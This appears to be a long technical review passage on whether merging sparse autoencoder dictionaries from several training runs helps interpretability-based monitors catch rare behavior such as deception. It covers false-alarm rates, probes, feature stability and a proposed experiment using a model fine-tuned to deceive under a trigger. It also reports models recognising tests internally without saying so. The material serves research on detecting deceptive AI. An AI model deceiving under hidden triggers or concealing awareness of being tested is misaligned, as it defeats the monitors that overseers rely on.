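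A monitor for rare behavior needs a very low false-alarm rate. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains deception, and a monitor catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of harmless conversations. In a million conversations, it would raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000 harmless conversations.

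Using several runs could, in principle, make the monitor much more accurate. Suppose five runs each contain a copy of the feature, each copy has the error rates above, and the monitor raises an alarm only if at least three copies fire. If the copies make mistakes independently, the detection rate rises to 99% and the false-alarm rate falls to about 1 in 100,000, but if they all make the same mistakes, neither rate changes. Real copies probably share most of their mistakes, since Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 between the coefficients of matched features.

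### How auditors use features

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a typical audit. Researchers start with transcripts in which a model behaved worryingly and look for important features active in them, such as features for distress or awareness of being tested. They can then use these features as probes on other transcripts, or trace how the features contributed to the model's output. The SAE therefore helps researchers decide what to look for before they have labeled examples.

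The method is hard to apply in practice because many features relate to syntax or particular words rather than safety, and because there are so many activations to inspect. With 64 active features per token, a 500-token answer has 32,000 activations. Concatenating the dictionaries of eight such SAEs would raise this to 256,000, while a merged dictionary that kept 64 active features per token would leave it unchanged.

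Anthropic reports one attempt to reduce the load, the turn-averaged SAE. This SAE is trained on activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation, so each turn has only one set of active features. The researchers trained one on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and compared it with an ordinary SAE. In one test conversation, the model incorrectly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's most active features were about digits and arithmetic, while the top turn-averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

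A language model judge preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to identify the right turn from ten using only the features, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones. Averaging discards detail, which could make a monitor worse at detecting brief events. For example, a signal that appears on only one token of a 500-token turn has 1/500 of its original strength in the average.

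### What Anthropic runs in production

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that monitors that read activations have become more urgent for Anthropic because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Developers can often catch problems by reading a model's written reasoning. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

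The monitors that Anthropic already runs in production are based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The update also describes a broader shift in the team's work, from a long-term effort to break models down into interpretable components toward safety research that should be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

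*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced one such tool, the natural language autoencoder. One language model describes an activation in words, and another reconstructs the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the reconstruction accurate. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. Agents equipped with the method also beat the baselines on a benchmark for investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

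These results make merging SAE dictionaries less urgent, because SAEs are no longer the obvious basis for a monitor. But the underlying problem remains, because natural language autoencoders are also trained, and two training runs could produce autoencoders that describe the same activation differently. The same kind of repeated-run experiment could test whether this happens.

### Features compared with linear probes

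A linear probe is a simpler alternative to an SAE. Researchers label some activations as examples of a behavior and others as harmless, then train a direction w and an offset b so that

w · x + b

is positive for the examples and negative for the rest. In a ReLU SAE, a feature fires on a token when its encoder score, which has the same form, is positive. A detector that uses a single feature is therefore also a linear classifier. The difference is that SAE training chose its direction without labels, whereas the probe's training can choose any direction that separates the labeled examples.

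A probe trained on plenty of labeled examples similar to the monitored conversations should do at least about as well as any single feature, including a merged one. Averaging copies of a feature from several runs gives a better estimate of the direction that the individual SAEs approximate, but this may not be the direction that best separates deceptive text from honest text. A feature is more useful than a probe when labels are scarce or when nobody yet knows which behavior to label.

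A study of single neurons supports the same conclusion. A model's neurons don't depend on the seed of any SAE, so a monitor based on them avoids disagreement between dictionaries. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by the passages that activate them and by their effects on the model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models, a task for which the auditor would have no labels.

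During 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also moved from the more ambitious goal of reverse-engineering models to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team had earlier published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks. A merged dictionary would have to overcome whatever caused those results, which may have had little to do with instability between seeds.

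### How much stable features contribute

Keeping only the features that recur makes more sense if those features also do most of the work. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 by switching features off:

1. Choose N stable features at random and set their coefficients to zero.
2. Measure how much explained variance falls.
3. Put the damaged reconstruction into GPT-2 in place of the original activation, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token.
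4. Do the same with 4N unstable features.
5. Repeat with ten random draws for every N.

They used four times as many unstable features because these fire less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. If anything, this slightly overcorrects for frequency, since 100 stable features produce about 0.44 activations per token and 400 unstable ones produce about 0.72.

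Removing the unstable features reduced explained variance only slightly and had a modest effect on prediction. Removing far fewer stable features hurt both considerably more. Stable features also reach higher coefficients, which probably explains part of the difference.

This is good evidence in favor of stable features for describing GPT-2 in general, but weaker evidence for monitoring, because the experiment averages over ordinary text. If a feature fires on one token in 100,000 and removing it raises the next-token loss there by 1, a large increase, the average loss rises by only 0.00001. A feature for rare deception would therefore look unimportant in this test even if a monitor depended on it.

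### Stable features are easier to describe

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared how well automated descriptions fit stable and unstable features. A language model described each feature from passages that activate it, then used the description to predict whether the feature fires in 14 other passages. Stable features were about 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to get a perfect score.

The descriptions also differed in content. Unstable features often responded to spelling, such as words starting with "Tor", while many stable features responded to phrases or meanings, such as expressions of uncertainty. Among features whose descriptions predicted reasonably well, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones.

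Filtering for stability could therefore remove some of the features that waste an auditor's time, though fewer than these percentages suggest. The comparison covered 1,020 unstable features and 6,547 stable ones, so "substring" appeared in the descriptions of about 400 unstable features and 740 stable ones. Deleting all the unstable features would remove only about a third of these spelling features, and the auditor would need another way to filter out the rest.

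### Merged dictionaries on detection tasks

Gadgil and colleagues tested ensembles of eight SAEs on a small model, Pythia-70M. In the detection task, they averaged each feature's coefficient over a text, then picked the feature whose average differed most between texts with and without a concept. They trained a simple classifier on that feature, and another on the two best features together, and measured accuracy on new texts. The concepts were the sentiment of Amazon reviews, the programming language of code, the topic of news articles and the language of European Parliament documents.

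As before, bagging keeps every feature, boosting trains each SAE on the remaining error, and the expanded SAE matches the ensemble in size.

| Concept | Expanded SAE, one feature | Bagging, one feature | Boosting, one feature | Bagging, two features | Boosting, two features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review sentiment | 0.600 | 0.631 | 0.624 | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| Programming language | 0.682 | 0.715 | 0.682 | 0.718 | 0.725 |
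| News topic | 0.746 | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.765 | 0.803 |
| Document language | 0.942 | 0.943 | 0.920 | 0.943 | 0.963 |

With one feature, bagging beat the expanded SAE on three of the four tasks, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap on every task. Gadgil and colleagues conclude that ensembling is slightly better on all four, which is true only if one picks the better of the two ensemble methods for each task. Both ensemble methods beat a single SAE of the original size. Bagging doesn't change any feature, so its advantage must come from having eight dictionaries to choose from.

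The columns for two features show that adding a second feature raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points on average for boosting, but by only about 1 point for bagging. A plausible reason is that the second-best feature in a bagged ensemble is often another run's copy of the best one and adds little information. A monitor that combines several features would have the same problem unless someone grouped the copies first.

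### Why duplicates hurt when the task is removal

The other task was removing a spurious correlation. Gadgil and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of two professions a short biography described, but in the training set everyone in one profession was a man and everyone in the other was a woman. The classifier therefore learned to rely partly on gender. They removed the 20 features most closely linked to gender and tested the classifier on a balanced set.

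The score is

(A_removed − A_biased) / (A_balanced − A_biased)

where A_biased is the accuracy of the original classifier, A_removed is its accuracy after the features are gone, and A_balanced is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. If these are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.90, for example, the score is 0.02/0.30 = 0.07, so the removal closed 7% of the gap.

| Professions | Expanded SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
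|---|---|---|---|
| Professor and nurse | 0.047 | 0.021 | 0.066 |
| Architect and journalist | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Surgeon and psychologist | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| Attorney and teacher | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.029 |

All the scores are low, and the best closed less than 7% of the gap. Bagging did worst on every pair, and on three of the four pairs its confidence interval lies entirely below that of the expanded SAE. It also did worse than a single SAE of the original size. Boosting had the highest averages, but its intervals overlap those of the expanded SAE.

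Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the bagged ensemble contains more than 20 similar gender features, so removing 20 leaves many in place. If each of eight SAEs had the same 20 equally important gender features, removing those 20 from a single SAE would remove all the gender information they carry. The ensemble would have 160 copies, each with one-eighth of the original coefficient, so removing 20 would remove only 12.5% of that information.

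Gadgil and colleagues saw similar trends when they increased the number of features removed, which suggests that duplicates may not be the whole explanation. A more informative test would let the ensemble remove exactly eight times as many features as a single SAE.

### The pooled dictionary on the same kinds of task

Gerasimov and colleagues removed near-duplicates before selecting the features most likely to reappear, so their pooled dictionary should avoid the worst of this problem. They compared it with an ordinary TopK SAE on four tests from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs:

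| Test | What a higher score means | Ordinary SAE | Pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | A single feature detects a known concept more accurately | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| AutoInterp | Descriptions predict better when features fire | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Spurious-correlation removal | Removing 20 features corrects more of a classifier's bias | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Removing 20 features harms the classifier for one concept more than those for others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

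The pooled SAE did better on the two tests that read features but, like bagging, worse on the two that remove them. Exact copies can't explain the worse removal results here, but one possible reason is that features from different runs divide the same concept in different ways. Two such features could have a similarity of 0.6, count as distinct under the 0.7 rule, and still represent much the same information, so removing one would leave part of the concept behind.

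Gerasimov and colleagues give no error bars, so part or all of each difference could also be ordinary variation between SAEs. The largest relative change is the 16% fall in targeted probe perturbation.

The partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues trailed fully trained SAEs by only 0.03 on similar tests, so the pooled SAE's gains of 0.032 and 0.017 are large by comparison. But because partly random SAEs do almost as well as fully trained ones on such tests, even a real gain wouldn't mean much for a monitor.

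### Whether a matched feature has the same effect

A monitor should still work after someone replaces its SAE with one from another run. Li studied a related question by removing a feature from an image model's activations, separately removing its match from another run, and comparing the effects on the model's final output. Li compared these changes in output on images the SAEs hadn't seen, using the same error measure as for comparing features directly. The limit is again 0.25, so a second change that points in the same direction as the first but is half as large just passes.

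Li used two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in three settings. Each setting had five ReLU SAEs trained with different seeds. Li drew 128 features at random from each SAE and matched them one to one with features in each of the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

| Setting | Features per SAE | Active per token | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
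| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 58% |

(A token here is the vector for one patch of an image.)

No pairs passed in two of the controls, one where the second SAE kept its random decoder directions and learned only its encoder, and one where Li shuffled the matches among the trained SAEs' features. In a third control, with SAEs trained on artificial activations, only one of 5,120 pairs passed. A lenient test therefore can't explain the passes among real pairs.

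The same features tend to pass in different runs. If every SigLIP feature had the same independent 41% chance of passing in each run, only about 3% would pass in all four, but 33% did. The reappearance probabilities on GPT-2 follow the same pattern.

In these settings, pairs passed only if their encoder and decoder similarities were both above 0.7, but not all pairs that met this rule passed. Of those that met it, 59% passed at DINOv2's layer 6, 79% for SigLIP and 89% at DINOv2's layer 11. A much stricter rule, requiring a decoder similarity of at least 0.96 and an encoder similarity of at least 0.71, correctly predicted the outcome for over 96% of all pairs. The best predictor was the error at the edited layer, described earlier, which was correct for nearly 99% of pairs or more.

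Some features without a good match might still exist in the other run, split across several features. Li checked this by fitting a weighted sum of all the other SAE's features to the missing one. Of the 544 to 2,048 poorly matched pairs in each setting, at most 11 passed after this fit. In these models, the other run usually couldn't reproduce the missing feature's effect even with all its features available. A reproducible subspace may therefore not be enough, because it can recur without the other run having any combination of features that is active on the right tokens.

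### How far this reaches monitoring

Li studied image models, and the share of passing pairs varied almost sixfold across three settings, so we can't assume a particular figure for a language model.

The test can also be too strict for monitoring, because it measures the effect of removing a feature, while a monitor only reads it. If a feature's match always fires on the same tokens with a third of the coefficient, the pair fails because removing the match has too small an effect. A monitor could still use the match by dividing its alarm threshold by three.

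In other cases the test is too lenient. Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 1 on 1,000 tokens, and its match has the same direction and coefficient on 800 of them but doesn't fire on the other 200. At the edited layer, the error is 200/1,000 = 0.2, which is within the limit. If the deceptive passages all fall within those 200 tokens, the monitor will miss them all.

A monitor's operators also need to know that a feature's description still holds after retraining. Li used labeled objects in the images to test whether features that pass keep the same name in the other run, but the labels provided names for too few features to answer the question. People might still describe two features differently even if their effects are similar overall.

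Updating the language model is a harder case than retraining the SAE because the activations change as well. Neither Li's experiment nor the GPT-2 experiments cover model updates. Someone would have to recheck every feature on the new model, whether the feature came from one run or ten.

### A test on rare behavior

The tasks on which Gadgil and colleagues and Gerasimov and colleagues report results involve common concepts such as sentiment and gender, or measure general properties of the features. They leave open whether a merged dictionary would detect a rare, safety-relevant behavior better than a single SAE would. The following experiment could answer this:

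1. Take an open language model and fine-tune it to deceive users under a known condition. Researchers call such a model a model organism. Shone and Dunlap used several, including models with hidden triggers.
2. Train 50 SAEs on it with different seeds, using text in which the deception appears at a known low rate. Divide them into five groups of ten, and build one merged dictionary from each group.
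3. Use 20 labeled conversations to choose the best feature in every single SAE and merged dictionary. Repeat this with 200.
4. Train a linear probe on the same labeled conversations, and choose the best single neuron.
5. Set every detector's threshold so that it flags one harmless conversation in 10,000. With 300,000 harmless conversations, this means about 30 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within about a third.
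6. Measure what share of 200 new deceptive conversations each detector catches. These should cover topics that didn't appear in the labeled set.
7. Repeat the experiment with the deception ten times rarer in the SAEs' training text.

The comparison must also account for the merged dictionary's use of ten runs. A researcher who has trained ten SAEs can skip the merging and search all of them for the best feature, as in bagging. The merged dictionary therefore has to beat the best feature from its ten source SAEs, chosen with the same labels, as well as the average single SAE.

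Comparing five merged dictionaries shows how much detection varies among them. If they all catch 80% of the deceptive conversations, while single SAEs catch between 40% and 90%, merging would be worthwhile even if some single SAEs did better, because the operators of a monitor wouldn't need to worry about a bad training seed. If the linear probe catches 95%, however, the choice between dictionaries would matter only for behaviors that nobody has labeled.

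The compute needed is considerable but manageable. In the ensemble experiments, one SAE for Gemma 2 2B took 11 hours to train on a single GPU, so 50 SAEs of that size would take about 550 GPU-hours. The rarer condition in step 7 changes the training text, so it needs another 50 SAEs and would double the GPU time.

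## What merging removes or conceals

Merging can delete the feature that a monitor for rare behavior relies on, which may cause the monitor to fail. It can also break up structure that appears in every run but in a different form each time, and it can make errors shared by all the runs look like well-supported results.

### Features that few runs find

Suppose each run has an independent 10% chance of learning a certain feature. The chance that at least one of ten runs finds it is

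1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

A merging rule that requires at least three runs keeps the feature with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ − 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸ = 0.07

The three subtracted terms are the chances that the feature appears in zero, one or two runs. So the concatenated dictionary contains the feature about 65% of the time and the merged one about 7% of the time. A single run contains it 10% of the time, so training ten SAEs and merging them is slightly less likely to produce this feature than training only one.

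| Chance in each run | All features of ten runs | Merged, at least two runs | Merged, at least three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 26% | 7% |
| 20% | 89% | 62% | 32% |
| 30% | 97% | 85% | 62% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Under the three-run rule, merging makes the dictionary more likely to contain a feature that has more than about a 13% chance of appearing in each run, and less likely to contain one with a lower chance.

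Training more SAEs helps only if the rule requires a feature to appear in a fixed number of runs. If a feature has a 10% chance of appearing in each of 100 runs, a rule requiring at least three runs keeps it 99.8% of the time, while a rule requiring at least 30% of runs almost never does. The filter in cNMF, which missed some rare cell types, requires a share of runs. With a fixed number, however, the dictionary keeps growing as runs are added, because more features reach the threshold.

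The features at risk may not be worth much. On GPT-2, as Gerasimov and colleagues found, unstable features fire less often than stable ones and mostly respond to surface details such as spelling, which few monitors need. But the features just above the 5% cutoff for "unstable" look different:

| Reappearance probability | "Substring" in description | "Phrase" in description |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 38.9% | 4.1% |
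| 5% to 10% | 20.9% | 20.5% |
| 95% or more | 11.3% | 32.0% |

The middle row covers only 220 features, so its percentages are uncertain by about five points. Still, the three-run rule deletes most features in this group, and about a fifth of them seem to respond to phrases.

The firing rates also provide little evidence about rare behavior. Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, or about one in 560, which is frequent compared with deception that occurs in one conversation out of 10,000. A feature for such deception may be too rare for any run to learn, in which case merging would not be the reason it is missing.

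One remedy is to add more examples of the behavior to the SAEs' training text. If this raised the feature's chance of appearing in each run from 10% to 30%, the three-run rule would keep it 62% of the time. Another is to store the features that fail the rule in a second list, which auditors can search when the main dictionary has no suitable feature.

### Important features that rarely match

When Gerasimov's group switched off random samples of unstable features, GPT-2's predictions worsened only slightly, but an average over random samples can hide a small group of important features. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK SAEs on ten language models and ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero on its own. In five of the models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 44 to 48 of the 50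 most important features had no match in another run, compared with an expected 19 to 27 for 50 features chosen at random.

The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often the first token. They are so large that a single direction, the first principal component, accounts for over 93% of the variance in these five models. An SAE has to reconstruct this direction and can do so in infinitely many ways.

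For example, suppose the main direction is (1, 0, 0) and the activation is (12, 0, 0). One run has the features (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), which add up to the activation with a coefficient of 10 each. Another run does equally well with (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). Every cross-run pair has a cosine similarity of 0.36, so nothing matches. Removing the second feature from the first run leaves (6, 8, 0), with a squared error of 100, of which 64 comes from the second coordinate because the two features no longer cancel there. The same seems to happen in real models. In four of them, removing only the part of each important feature that is perpendicular to the main direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage from removing the whole feature.

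These features make up only about 1% of a dictionary. Across all features, Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility, which fits the results on GPT-2. But a reproducibility filter would delete nearly all of this 1%, leaving the merged dictionary unable to reconstruct the largest component of the activations. Only about half of the dictionaries also had a feature that recurred in every run and pointed almost exactly along the main direction.

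The effect isn't universal. In two Gemma models, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features had a match. On GPT-2, leaving the first token out of the importance measure raised the share with a match from 5.5% to 70%, which means much of the apparent importance came from that position.

To address this, Delisle and Tan subtract the main direction from the activations, train the SAE on the rest, and add the direction back afterward. In the affected models, this raised the share of top features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. A consensus dictionary could likewise store the main direction once and merge only what remains. This wouldn't fix instability in general, because the matching rate over the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%.

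### Different directions for the same subspace

Features can also fail to match because runs represent the same subspace with different directions. Suppose run 1 has three features in a plane, at 0°, 120° and 240°, and run 2 has three in the same plane, at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each run can reconstruct every point in the plane with non-negative coefficients. But the closest cross-run pairs are 60° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so a filter with a threshold of 0.7 drops all six features, and the merged dictionary loses a plane that both runs could reconstruct.

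If run 2 were rotated by only 30°, the closest pairs would have a similarity of 0.87. The merge would average them into features at 15°, 135° and 255° and count each one as found in both runs. The merged features would still span the plane, but their three directions would be arbitrary, and an auditor who tried to interpret them one by one could be misled.

Gerasimov and colleagues give three pieces of evidence that GPT-2's unstable features behave somewhat like this. They first measured effective rank. For a set of feature directions with singular values σₖ, it is

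exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), where pₖ = σₖ / Σ σⱼ

and it equals the number of dimensions if the features use all of them equally. This is the measure behind the earlier figures of 59% to 65% of the space for unstable features and about 80% for stable ones, which come from sets of equal size.

They then took the r directions that best capture the unstable features of one run. These directions captured nearly as much of another run's unstable features as that run's own best r directions did. Finally, they trained a classifier to recognize unstable features from their directions alone, and it worked about as well on other runs as on the run it was trained on. Unstable features therefore tend to occupy the same part of the space in each run.

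It is less clear how closely these regions agree, because large subspaces overlap by chance. Delisle and Tan studied a related group, the features unusually well aligned with the main direction, and scored the overlap of two runs' subspaces from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). GPT-2 scored 0.683, compared with 0.592 for random subspaces of the same size. Pythia-6.9B, whose subspace is much smaller, scored 0.274, compared with 0.029 for random subspaces. When the scores are rescaled so that 0 means chance and 1 means identical, the nine models fall between 0.19 and 0.42, so the subspaces recur only in part. Gerasimov's unstable features are a different set, and their overlap could be higher or lower.

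The synthetic test from the first section shows that shared low-dimensional structure can produce unstable features. The features for the 20 true directions in one plane had a reappearance probability of about 0.25, but as a group they were more similar across runs than chance would predict.

"The same plane with a different basis" is a simplification even here. A threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46° on either side, so matches can span a quarter of the circle. If another run had 20 directions spread around the plane, almost any direction in it would have a match. A probability of 0.25 suggests that the runs learned very few features for the plane, or that their features also pointed partly out of it.

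The true features were still partly recoverable from what the SAE left unexplained. Gerasimov's group selected activations on which exactly one unstable feature fired, subtracted the contributions of all the other features, and clustered the results. The cluster centers were considerably closer to the true features than the SAE's own directions were. But the method required knowing the number of true features in the plane, and putting the centers into the decoder and retraining the encoder didn't improve explained variance.

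### Merging subspaces

A better merge would combine the subspaces themselves. The following procedure is a construction, not a tested method:

1. In each run, take the features that failed the reproducibility filter and divide them into groups that span few dimensions.
2. Find perpendicular directions of length 1 that span each group, and put them in the columns of a matrix B. The matrix P = BBᵀ then projects any activation onto the group's subspace.
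3. Match groups across runs by the overlap of their subspaces. Keep a match only if the overlap clearly exceeds that of random groups of features.
4. Average the P matrices of the matched groups and find the eigenvectors of the average. Keep those with eigenvalues near 1.
5. Store these eigenvectors as one block, together with the number of runs that support it.

In the example with three features per run, both runs have the same P, so averaging recovers the shared plane exactly even though no features match. If one run's subspace contained the x and y axes and another's contained x and z, the average would have eigenvalues of 1 for x and ½ for y and z. Each eigenvalue shows how widely the runs agree on that direction. A monitor could use the length and direction of an activation's projection onto the block instead of a single coefficient.

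*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) provides a possible tool for step 1, k-subspace clustering, which resembles k-means but fits each group with a subspace instead of a center. Levinson applied it to one SAE with 16,384 features on Gemma-2-9B and selected 13 groups that seemed to form triangles or similar shapes. The main test was whether a position within the shape predicted the model's next token better than the best single feature in the group did. Five of the 13 groups passed on at least one of two sets of examples, while none of the three comparison groups built from random features did.

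A second test, steering the model's output, didn't separate the real groups from the random ones. This matters for subspace merging because groups without real structure can pass a weak test, just as consensus clustering can find stable clusters in data that form a single cloud. A shared subspace also doesn't guarantee that runs are interchangeable. In Li's image models, a run that lacked a feature found in another run usually couldn't reproduce that feature's effect, even using all of its own features.

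### Concepts that follow a curve

Some concepts don't fill a flat subspace but follow a curve or surface within it. Models represent the days of the week roughly as a circle, for instance, with neighboring days next to each other. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call such shapes manifolds and distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent them:

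- In capture, a small fixed group of features spans the whole shape, and the same features fire at every point on it.
- In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the shape.
- In dilution, many features with overlapping ranges cover it, and no small group is sufficient.

The results on Llama-3.1-8B mostly showed dilution. Reconstructing a manifold took many more features than the manifold has dimensions. On a manifold for years, some features fired for years ending in a particular digit, and others responded to the decade.

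Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the instability between runs, because there are many equally valid ways to divide a curve. Their main experiments compare types of SAE, not seeds, so the explanation is a plausible interpretation more than a measured result. If it is right, merging can leave gaps. Suppose every run covers all the decades of the twentieth century, but only the features for the 1920s and the 1990s happen to match. The merged dictionary would contain only those two, and a reader couldn't tell from it that every run had covered the other decades.

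Cosine similarity is a poor guide to which features belong to the same manifold, since features for distant parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with the pattern of firing. They fit an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if feature i fires and −1 if it doesn't, and the first sum covers every pair of features once. hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other features. Features that divide a curve between them exclude each other, so a strongly negative J is also a sign that two features belong together.

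In a test on nine features, three each for colors, days and temperature, the Ising model and a simpler measure of features firing together separated the three concepts most clearly, while cosine similarity failed to separate them. The test was small, but the method also found a previously unknown manifold for the degree of uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues consider such grouping a workaround, because features that respond to several concepts blur the pattern.

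To merge dictionaries, researchers could find these groups within each run, then compare whole groups across runs on the same text. A group of five features in one run and a group of eight in another could count as the same manifold if both cover the same range of years.

### Mistakes that every run makes

In all the cases above, a consensus dictionary contains too little. It can also contain features that are wrong in every run, because the runs share their data, loss and architecture.

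Feature absorption shows how the loss can favor a mistake. In the earlier example, a general "dog" feature stops firing on border collies because the border-collie feature has taken over the dog direction. Chanin and colleagues prove in *A is for Absorption* (2024) that this lowers the sparsity penalty at every step while reconstruction stays perfect. A simple case shows why. Suppose the two true directions are perpendicular, and let δ measure absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. If every direction keeps a length of 1, the total of the two coefficients on a border collie is

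√(1 + δ²) + 1 − δ

The sparsity penalty falls from 2 without absorption to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. Training therefore pushes toward more absorption from any starting level, whatever the seed. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but absorption frees one of its k active slots for another feature.

The effect of merging on absorption depends on whether the runs have the same exceptions. Suppose ten runs each learn a "dog" feature that skips one breed. If every run skips a different breed, the average of the ten coefficients is still 90% of the correct value on each of those breeds, so merging mostly repairs the damage. If all ten skip border collies, the merged feature skips them too, and it looks especially reliable because it appeared in all ten runs.

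A different training loss might fix a shared exception, but more runs with the same loss can't. *C²R*, by Jin, Wang and colleagues, penalizes features with similar directions for firing together, so that each concept has one consistent feature across the whole batch. They report less splitting and absorption on three language models without a loss in reconstruction quality. Merging SAEs trained with different losses could also help, for the same reason that Simpson's group combined different clustering algorithms.

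Runs can also reach equally low losses without learning the right features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, created data from 256 known features in 64 dimensions, with an average of up to eight active at a time, and trained 200 ReLU SAEs in ten settings. Reconstruction was nearly perfect in every run, but no run recovered the full set of features. For a typical true feature, the closest learned direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the setting, compared with about 0.34 for random directions. The SAEs also activated 12 to 28 times as many features as the true description used. Doubling the training time raised the typical similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729 in the best-aligned of the settings with 256 learned features.

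The 20 runs in each setting ended with losses that matched to three decimal places, but they may still have learned different features. Plascencia doesn't report the similarity between different runs' directions, and the other results don't determine it. If two runs each have a direction with a similarity of 0.73 to the same true feature, the similarity between those two directions could be anything from about 0.07 to 1. If their errors were unrelated, it would be about 0.53, and a consensus filter would reject most of the features, which would be a useful warning. With shared errors, the filter would accept them, and the merged dictionary would be reproducible but wrong. Plascencia has released trained SAEs from the study, so someone could check this without training new ones.

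These results may not extend to language models. Plascencia used a basic type of SAE, a single fixed set of true features, and data in which many features were active relative to the number of dimensions. In Tang and colleagues' synthetic experiments, an ordinary TopK SAE recovered most of the true features. Absorption isn't inevitable either. Even when every feature in Plascencia's data belonged to a pair in which one feature implied the other, no learned feature met the study's definition of a merged pair.

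### How much independent support a count represents

A high reappearance count can't distinguish a real feature from a shared error if both recur equally often. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be either, and both kinds appear in 90% of runs. Finding it in ten out of ten runs leaves the odds even. Suppose researchers then change the text or the loss in three more runs, so that the error would appear in each with a probability of 20%, while a real feature would still appear with a probability of 90%. If the candidate appears in all three, the odds that it is real rise to (0.9/0.2)³, or about 91 to 1.

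The major stability studies vary less than this. Gerasimov and colleagues and Lim and colleagues gave every run the same data in the same order, so a feature that reappears in 95 of 95 runs has been tested with 95 different starting points but only one sequence of text.

Data order alone may have little effect on how many features match across runs. In Delisle and Tan's standard experiments, where the seed also determined the order of the data, 46.6% of GPT-2 features had a match. In another of their experiments, with the order fixed, 45.8% did. However, the two experiments selected features slightly differently, and each run drew about 82 million samples from only 5 million activations. Order probably matters less when an SAE trains on every activation about 16 times than when it makes a single pass through a large dataset. Neither experiment tests whether features survive a change of text.

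### Keeping the disagreement

Much of the information that merging removes would be cheap to keep. A plain list of merged features makes one that three runs found look the same as one that all ten found. The count itself also needs some context, since the deduplication example showed that two unrelated features can both count as matches for a third. A useful record for each merged feature would include:

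| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Number of runs with a match, and the matching rule | How widely the feature recurs |
| What differed between the runs | Whether the count reflects only new seeds or also new text |
| Lowest similarity between any two copies | Two different features merged into one |
| Tokens on which some copies fire and others don't | Exceptions due to absorption, if the runs differ in them |
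| Reappearance after any further tuning | Features that drifted after the merge |

Li recommends that studies report how many matched pairs have similar effects on the model's output, as well as how many have high cosine similarity. Both numbers would be useful for a merged dictionary, because a feature can have a similar direction in each run without having the same effect.

Storing the discarded features takes little space. The encoders and decoders of ten GPT-2 SAEs with 16,384 features each contain about 250 million numbers, or roughly one gigabyte. If a monitor later misses an incident, investigators could search the stored features to check whether the merging rule discarded one that would have detected it.

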